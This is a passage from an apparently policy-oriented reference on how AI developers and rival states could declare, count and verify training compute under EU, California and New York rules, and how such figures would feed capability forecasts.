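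An analyst can also forecast from a lag instead of from compute. An analyst who assumed that the best Chinese model was 4 to 10 months behind would place it about 5 to 12 points below the frontier. That range is narrower than the typical error of a line fitted to compute alone, and the method doesn't require a declaration. But it applies only to the best model a rival has released, and a declaration would be most useful for unreleased models.

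### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

The cases so far compare a small developer's compute, which outsiders can calculate, with a large developer's, which they have to guess. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that many of those guesses were too high. According to IT之家, he also said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs to train Claude.

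A much higher figure had appeared a few days earlier, when David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was arguing against a proposed US federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The subheading of EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) attributes to him the claim that leading frontier models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, and the article itself repeats the figure without giving a source. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) shows that Sacks had attacked the same threshold in October, in a post that began "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?"

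Others had reached 10^27 by calculation. A contributor to *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong discussion, estimated the compute of two large models, one of them Anthropic's Mythos, from the electricity available to a leading company in late 2025. The calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips with a combined speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, running for three months (7.9 million seconds) at 40% of that speed:

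(4 × 10^20) × (7.9 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The figure shows what a company could have done with those chips, which may differ from what Anthropic did. It also assumes training in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. An Nvidia H100 runs about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, the 16-bit format, so the same chips would perform about half as many operations in BF16.

McCandlish and Sacks could both be right, because McCandlish spoke of most models and the figure attributed to Sacks concerns the leading ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks the models below that level probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, which would be at least three times too high for any that used less than 10^26. He now suspects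 they are smaller than he had assumed and were trained in BF16.

Both men also had a policy position to defend. Sacks argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch companies far below the frontier, which is more plausible if the figure for the frontier is high. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, and a low figure supports that proposal because the higher threshold would miss capable models. But McCandlish has access to Anthropic's records, and he acknowledged that publishing the information would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. His account also fits what Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10^25 for it.

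The forecasting rule is fairly accurate for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, if Nesov is right that the model used just under 10^26 FLOP. Starting from GPT-5, the rule forecasts a score of about 160, and the model scored 156. The forecast would have matched the score if Anthropic had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who assumed 10^27 FLOP would have forecast 172. For this model, a true declaration would have reduced the analyst's error from 16 points to about 4, with the remainder due to uncertainty about Anthropic's methods.

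McCandlish himself is more sceptical. He said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. He added that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admitted that it can't see their figures. If Anthropic is right, forecasts based on an average developer would tend to underestimate its models.

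### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Ho's essay argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To close such a gap, a method has to help poorer developers much more than richer ones, because an improvement that everyone adopts leaves the ratio unchanged. Ho considers three ways a poorer developer might gain.

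A company with little compute might invent better methods faster, because it has to economize and can risk trying an unusual design when its training runs are small. Ho thinks the richer developers still have the advantage. They can run more experiments, which take up most of the compute at AI companies, and they pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also produced many of the main advances, including reasoning models.

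A state with little compute might copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the state would need time to work out the method and then perhaps three months to train a model, while the leaders kept improving their own. Richer developers can copy too, especially from open models.

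Ho thinks distillation favors followers more than any other method does. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, 25 times the number needed to distil R1. Ho guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The leaders can keep their best models private, and a follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task.

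The ECI data fit this view reasonably well. If the best closed models used ten times as much compute as the best open ones and all developers were equally efficient, the gap would be about 12 points. The average gap since January 2026 has been 8 points, as if open developers had made up a factor of about two in compute through greater efficiency. They would have made up less on private tests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supports Ho's point that efficiency isn't confined to poorer developers. OpenAI trained this open-weight model with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in August 2025. It scored 141. GLM-4.6, which Zhipu AI released the next month, used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP and also scored 141. But Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored 146 with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so at least one Chinese developer did better than OpenAI on public tests at that scale.

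The weak point in Ho's argument is the assumed tenfold gap in compute. He published it in April 2026, before Kimi K3 and before McCandlish's disclosure. If most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, DeepSeek's V4-Pro used at least a tenth as much compute as any of them, and perhaps at least a fifth as much as the smaller ones. A several-fold gain from distillation would then make up much of the difference. Ho calls his evidence limited and doesn't rule out that another breakthrough like reasoning could let a poorer developer catch up.

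The tenfold gap also refers to a company's total compute, while a declaration would normally cover one training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. Two developers could declare equal figures for their finished models even if one had run ten times as many experiments to find its training method.

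## What a compute declaration must contain

A training compute figure depends on which work the developer counts. The most detailed official rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how a developer should work out whether its model has passed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement (*Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

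A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The notice should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it. Developers should make a first estimate before pre-training starts, so a notice may report planned compute rather than compute already used. Notices go to the EU's AI Office through a confidential system, so a foreign government would not normally see them. But two states that agreed to exchange declarations could adopt the same counting rules.

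### Two ways to count

A developer may choose its own method. The guidelines describe two, one of which starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed they reached on average. Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens from the start of this reference, whose training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could train it on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running for 18.4 days (1.59 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed:

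10,000 × (1.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The other method starts from the model's architecture. The developer multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, the guidelines accept the shortcut 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

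The Commission's final guidelines give no shortcut for estimating the training compute of mixture-of-experts models. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft released for comment, defined P in its compute formula as the number of parameters active in each pass, which works for sparse models too. A declaration for a sparse model should therefore state which parameters the developer counted.

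Developers can train with numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and the guidelines count every operation equally whatever the format. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, because it considers total operations the main driver of capability. The chips in the example above run about twice as fast in 8-bit format, so they could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the same 18.4 days, which would put the model over the EU threshold. An analyst estimating operations from the chips and training time therefore also needs to know the number format.

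The developer's estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The draft had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%, the limit that the Frontier Model Forum also recommends. The wider margin makes little difference to a capability forecast, because a 30% error shifts the forecast by less than 2 ECI points and forecasts typically miss by about 10. Leaving compute out of the count can affect the forecast much more.

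### What the EU rules include

The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including samples it discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10.

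If a developer builds a model by merging earlier models or starting from their parameters, its declaration must include the compute used to train those parameters.

The guidelines also list work that a developer may leave out:

- training the parent models used in distillation
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
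- exploratory research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them
- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- repeating calculations to save memory

Leaving out repeated calculations makes sense when predicting capability, since they add nothing to what the model learns. Other exclusions make the count depend on choices that don't affect capability. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. But a developer could then lower its total by publishing a dataset it had generated, without changing the model.

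The EU rules also treat earlier models unevenly. A developer must count an older model's training compute if it copies that model's parameters, but not if it trains on the model's outputs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing models through distillation and similar methods, expanding an existing model, and inference. The EU rules count fine-tuning, as well as expansion when the developer starts from existing parameters. They exclude the older model's training in distillation and any compute spent answering users.

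### A model with a large parent

Suppose that 2 trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are private synthetic data, written by the developer's own dense model with 400 billion parameters. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, generating the data took:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer used everything the larger model wrote and spent a negligible amount on post-training, the EU rules give a total of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, so the developer would not have to notify the Commission. (With a 30% margin of error, the true total could be as high as 1.03 × 10^25, just above it.)

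The parent also had to be trained. If it too learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Counted under the EU rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating 2 trillion private tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the 400-billion-parameter parent | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| All three | 4.4 × 10^25 | – |

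The full total is about 5.6 times the total under the EU rules. The two totals lead to forecasts about 9 ECI points apart.

A distilled model's compute figure should not include the compute used to train its parent. Including it would imply that the smaller model had learned everything the parent did, which was not true of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A developer may also distil several models from one parent, and adding the parent's compute to each declaration would count it several times. The developer should declare the parent separately and let the analyst decide how much weight to give it.

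The amount of discarded text can also change the total under the EU rules. If the developer had kept only one token in ten, the parent would have generated 20 trillion tokens using 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the smaller model. The total would then be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would cross the threshold if it kept less than about 43% of the parent's output.

### The objection to tracking synthetic data

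*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an AI industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the draft's requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argued that this compute has no direct connection to the data used in a training run, since a developer is unlikely to use an entire synthetic dataset. It also said that isolating the compute behind the portions a developer does use is technically infeasible.

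The Commission kept the requirement. Its final text counts everything the developer generated for the model, whether or not it was used, which avoids the problem of isolating portions. It also exempts public data and allows the wider margin of error. The draft had already allowed reasonable estimates when a developer buys synthetic data, or generates it with another company's model, and so may not know how much text the supplier discarded.

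The objection seems overstated for data that a developer generates itself. Calculating the generation compute requires only the model's size and a rough count of the tokens it generated. In the example above, a 50% error in the generation compute would change the total by 10%.

The companies' case is stronger for newer kinds of synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing text. Existing rules for counting FLOP do not neatly cover such work.

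The dispute matters less for predicting capability than for the law. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and it describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. The share in the example is about the same, and leaving that compute out would lower a forecast by only about 1 ECI point. Unless a developer discards most of the data it generates, an analyst would learn more from the name of the model that generated the data than from the amount of compute used.

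### What California and New York count

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

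| Work | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Not mentioned |
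| Exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |

A developer could reasonably read the two state laws as giving 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, compared with 7.9 × 10^24 under the EU rules. Two honest declarations for the same model could therefore differ by a quarter because of the rules alone.

The version of New York's frontier AI law that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, signed in March 2026, removed that provision.

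The provision would have missed cheap distillation in any case. $5 million buys about 2 × 10^24 FLOP on chips like the H100, at $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of peak speed. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took only about 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at the same rate.

Neither state requires a developer to publish its compute figure. The public report on each new model includes details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. An outsider could learn at most from such a report that the model had used more than 10^26 FLOP. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

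### What a single total leaves out

Even if every developer counted the same work, a single total would combine kinds of training that have very different effects. The reasoning training that helped o1 far outscore GPT-4o probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks spending that compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and because developers would otherwise have to remeasure compute after every round of fine-tuning. Since then, post-training compute has grown too large to ignore. A declaration that lists compute for each stage would let an analyst apply a scaling law to pre-training and account for the later stages separately.

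Outsiders struggle to work out how compute was split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, even for well-documented models. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, while Khatri and colleagues put the figure at 3.75%.

A total for one model also leaves out most of the work that went into developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of actual FLOP than of spending.

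The EU rules exclude most of the compute that developers use for research, and this compute would be hard to assign to a single model, since one experiment may improve several later models. To judge how quickly a rival's methods might improve, a state would need a separate figure for each developer's total annual research compute.

### The fields a predictor needs

The European Commission asks for more than compute to judge a model's capabilities. A developer that argues its model isn't among the most advanced, even though its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, data processing, training techniques and expected use of tools.

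A government trying to predict what a rival's model can do faces much the same task. The table lists the fields it would need, judging by the evidence on capability. They are filled in for the example model, with invented dates.

| Field | Entry for the example model | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by stage | Pre-training: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP; synthetic data: 1.6 × 10^24; post-training: negligible | Separates stages that have different effects on capability |
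| Parameters, total and active | 70 billion, all active | Checks the compute figure and shows how much each answer costs |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion, each used once | Shows how the developer divided compute between size and data |
| Origin of the data | 13 trillion public tokens; 2 trillion private synthetic tokens, none discarded | Points to skills the developer trained for |
| Parent models | Own model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Reveals ability gained through distillation |
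| Dates | Pre-training ended in March 2026; this version was ready in June | Allows comparison with models of the same age |
| Counting method | Architecture formula, 16-bit numbers, EU exclusions, 10% error | Makes figures from different developers comparable |

The dates are probably the most valuable addition for their size, because release date predicts the scores of recent large models much better than compute does. For an unreleased model, the date when training ended has to be used instead.

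The breakdown of compute by training stage matters almost as much, because of reasoning training. Parameter and token counts matter most when a developer divides its compute unusually, for example by training a small model on a very large amount of text.

The effect of the training data is harder to quantify, and a declaration could describe the data only in outline. If it stated that a tenth of the tokens were programming exercises, an analyst would at least know to expect a model better at programming than they would predict from total compute alone.

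Each version of a model also needs its own entry. Under the EU guidelines, all later training by the same developer counts as part of the same model, and the developer must monitor its total training compute for as long as the model is in use. But the notice is due when the model crosses the threshold. DeepSeek's July 2026 version of V4-Flash did far better than the April version after new post-training, so a declaration filed for the April version would have been badly out of date three months later.

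None of these fields measures how efficient the training recipe is, so an analyst still has to infer that from other models of the same age and from whatever the developer has released. The declaration would also not cover inference compute or tools. It is unclear how much the fields together would reduce forecasting errors, because the developers of most leading closed models don't publish this information.

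### Which fields reveal trade secrets

Developers would resist disclosing much of this list. The industry submission to the EU describes even the total compute as potentially "highly sensitive information", to be shared with regulators but not with companies that build on the model. Some of the other fields would reveal more than others.

The origin of the data is probably the most revealing item, because a competitor could copy a good data mixture without repeating the experiments that found it. A breakdown of compute by training stage would show how heavily a developer relies on reinforcement learning. The number of active parameters would let competitors estimate what each answer costs to produce, and companies that sell access to closed models have reason to hide that cost. Developers of open-weight models would give up less by disclosing this number, and DeepSeek already publishes its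 parameter and token counts.

Naming a parent model could expose a powerful system the developer has kept secret. The parent may also belong to someone else. Developers sometimes authorize distillation, but Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation warns that malicious actors can use it to copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. A developer that had copied a competitor's model this way would have to admit it to fill in the field honestly, and could only guess at the parent's training compute.

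Dates and counting methods reveal less about how to build a model. But the end date of training would show how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its released ones, and a full hardware calculation would show how efficiently it runs its chips. Denain and Wu assume that companies reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training, so the true figure would be useful to a competitor. A developer could avoid disclosing it by using the architecture formula instead.

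Rounding would protect some of these secrets while making the forecast only slightly less accurate. Rounding compute to one significant figure changes it by at most a factor of about 1.5, which shifts the forecast by at most about 2 ECI points. The developer could also state roughly how much of the training data was web text, code, mathematics and synthetic data without naming any sources.

The EU protects developers by keeping their notices confidential. That works less well between rival states, because the recipient may want its own companies to catch up. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets and information that affects national security from their public documents. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. If declarations between states followed a similar rule, an analyst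 would at least know which fields were missing and could widen the forecast's range to allow for them.

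## Checking a declaration from outside

Even a complete declaration is an unverified claim by the rival. Using only public evidence, another state might miss a threefold error in the declared compute of a well-documented model, or a thirtyfold error for a secretive developer's model. Satellite images can show that a site was too small for a training run of a given size, but not what was trained there. Agreed inspections could in principle reduce the error that might go unnoticed to a few percent, but most of the equipment they would need doesn't exist yet.

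### From power to compute

Outsiders can sometimes learn how much electricity a data center uses even when they can't count its chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, gives a formula that links the two:

power = PUE × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.08 for 2025. The server overhead of 1.82 covers the other hardware needed to make the chips work together. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one adds 1.08 × 1.82 × 700, or about 1,380 watts, to the facility's total. A facility that draws 13.8 megawatts (MW) could run about 10,000 H100s.

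The analyst then multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilization, as in the EU's hardware method. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed. If the 10,000 chips ran for 18.4 days, like those in the previous section's example, they performed between 4.7 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format. An analyst who didn't know the number format would have to double the upper figure, to 1.6 × 10^25. The full range is then more than threefold, even when the analyst knows the power, the type of chip and the dates exactly. It also holds only if the facility did nothing else during those days.

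Company statements are another source of power figures. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts OpenAI's annual power figures into computing capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. The result covers the whole company, so it gives no figure for any one model.

### How far off outside estimates are

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could plausibly be. The typical errors in the table are calculated on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

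| Grade | 90% range | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Factor of 2 | The developer reports everything except utilization |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Factor of 4 | The developer of MedBERT reported the chip and training time but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Factor of 8 | For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time |

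Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a rival's model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch rates the estimate "speculative", any declaration from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP would fall within its range. If Epoch rates it "confident", the range is 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The best estimates also depend most on the developer's honesty. When Epoch AI is confident in an estimate, it is usually because the developer published the model's parameter and token counts, or its hardware and training time. If a declaration agrees with that estimate, the developer has been consistent, but both numbers could still be wrong. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, but not the tokens used to train it. For an unreleased model, an outsider may have neither count.

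### What satellite images show at Horinger

Physical evidence doesn't depend on the developer's word. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies mainly on satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

They began with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the power computers use turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that four buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. They excluded a group of nearly identical buildings that had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips.

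They then looked for signs that the four buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower, and others had colored "ghosts" around the fans, which meant the blades were turning. By August 2026, three of the four were in use.

To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and use. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

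The type of chip makes a large difference to the capacity estimate. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the power of the computing equipment in use at 170 MW. By the formula above, without the PUE factor, that could power about 133,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the site used only H100s would overestimate its computing capacity by about 65%.

Epoch AI gives the site's peak speed as 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. Halving that for 16-bit numbers, the ratio for an H100, and assuming 40% utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) gives:

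(8.0 × 10^19) × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The site grew in stages, so the date of a training run also matters. The table applies the same calculation to each stage.

| Capacity from | H100-equivalents | Most compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

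An outside observer could use these figures to detect an exaggerated declaration. Suppose Huawei claimed in early December 2026 that it had trained a model at Horinger since August, using 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit format. Even at the top of Cottier and Bye's range, the run would have taken nearly seven months, not the roughly four months claimed.

An analyst could learn much less about a declaration that was too low, which is the more dangerous error because it would lead a government to underestimate its rival. At 40% utilization, the site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under four days. The images would not show whether the site had then trained a much larger model, trained several small ones or served users. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users.

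The rival may also have trained the model somewhere else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, based on chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. Horinger would be about 3% of that. A second estimate, based on how much work China's AI industry does, came to 2.8 million. It adds only limited support to the first, because its author already knew that figure from a colleague and admits that the second estimate involved more guesswork.

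Published estimates of China's total data center capacity agree less well, differing by a factor of 15 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Even an exact national total would barely narrow the estimate for one model, because 2.7 million H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. That is roughly 17 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run.

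### Accurate declarations and complete ones

To do better, the two states would have to agree on checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier has to confirm both that declarations of large-scale compute use are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centers.

Both parts affect a capability estimate. Inspectors might confirm that the previous section's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But they might not know that a 400-billion-parameter parent model existed unless they had also accounted for the rest of the developer's compute. The government would then have an accurate figure for a model that wasn't the rival's strongest. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the same division for audits of AI companies.

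Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check both parts, for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. The table combines the three that rely on people.

| Method | What it would check | What it needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Secure chips from suppliers that both states trust | Simple versions are common, but major technical problems remain |
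| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Suitable devices and small computing clusters that both states trust | Researchers still have to design the devices or identify existing ones |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running of declared work | Whether the work is reproducible and accounts for the site's total compute | Sensors, trusted clusters and good models of how much power each kind of work uses | Technical problems remain |
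| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Any part of the declaration | Informed staff who will talk, or intelligence access | Available with little preparation, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to these methods. They think that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that the technical methods need substantial research and testing to be dependable.

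### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a state could show that a data center had not carried out a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The operator would record what the chips were used for, and a verifier would re-run some of the declared work in a data center that both states trusted. The operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a run above the agreed size.

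The two states could begin inspections and chip counts as soon as they agreed on access. Re-running the work is harder, because the verifier needs the rival's code and data and the rival needs assurance that they won't leak. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they cover need years of research before they can be used. They think greater physical access can often make up for missing technology.

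Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, propose a similar system for companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what type of chip and for how many chip-hours. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or research that improves capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them.

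Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They say additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to misreport. This figure comes from a proposal, not a trial, and they wrote when they announced the scheme that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of 6% in one model's training compute would change the capability forecast by much less than one ECI point. But if 6% of Horinger's chip-hours over 90 days were unexplained, they would be enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is one and a half times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

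The published totals would not give the training compute of any particular model. An auditor with access to the log could add up a model's chip-hours, but would still need the utilization to convert them into FLOP. The totals would be more useful for estimating a company's research compute, which a declaration for one model leaves out. In Dean and Larsen's example, research on capabilities takes 64% of the company's compute.

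Dean and Larsen's system relies on an auditor that the company allows to see its records, but a rival state may not trust any auditor the other side would allow. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, outlines a design for that case. Devices attached to the network cables would record the data passing between machines. The verifier would receive only hashes of the data, which are short codes that would reveal any later change to it. The verifier could then pick records at random, and the operator would have to enter the originals into a sealed environment that re-ran the work and released only an agreed result.

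Cankaya wants the system to work with existing chips and ideally to cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. He also expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP would not be enough to guard against secret development, so he wants evidence that identifies each job. This evidence could also help an analyst predict capability by confirming other fields in the declaration, such as how compute was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The states would have to agree to disclose those details.

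### What researchers have built so far

Researchers have begun to test some of the components. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a bench test of whether the electric current into a chip matches the work its operator has declared. The check needs a reliable reference, and the study also examines what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt. A state would have to make such a check work across thousands of chips in a building its rival controls.

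Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that each answer came from it. A government testing a rival's commercial model could use these proofs to confirm that every test answer came from the same model, but not to learn how much compute the developer used to train it.

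Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checks on inference and considers it harder to verify that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. David suggests that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites to check that the centers stayed off.

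## A worked estimate with its error bars

Suppose a rival honestly declares that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst using a six-month-old curve of capability against compute would estimate that the model is about as capable as GPT-5. Correcting for the curve's age and for compute the rival may have left out raises the central estimate by about 6 ECI points, with an error of about 6 points in either direction.

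### The assumptions

All of these assumptions are illustrative:

- The rival finished the model in February 2026.
- The analyst's curve dates from August 2025 and passes through GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a capability of 2.65 on the original scale that Ho and colleagues use.
- Capability rises by 0.18 units per natural-log unit of compute, the slope for Meta's first LLaMA family.
- The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year.

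The curve then gives this capability for the declared compute:

2.65 + 0.18 × ln(5/6.6) = 2.60

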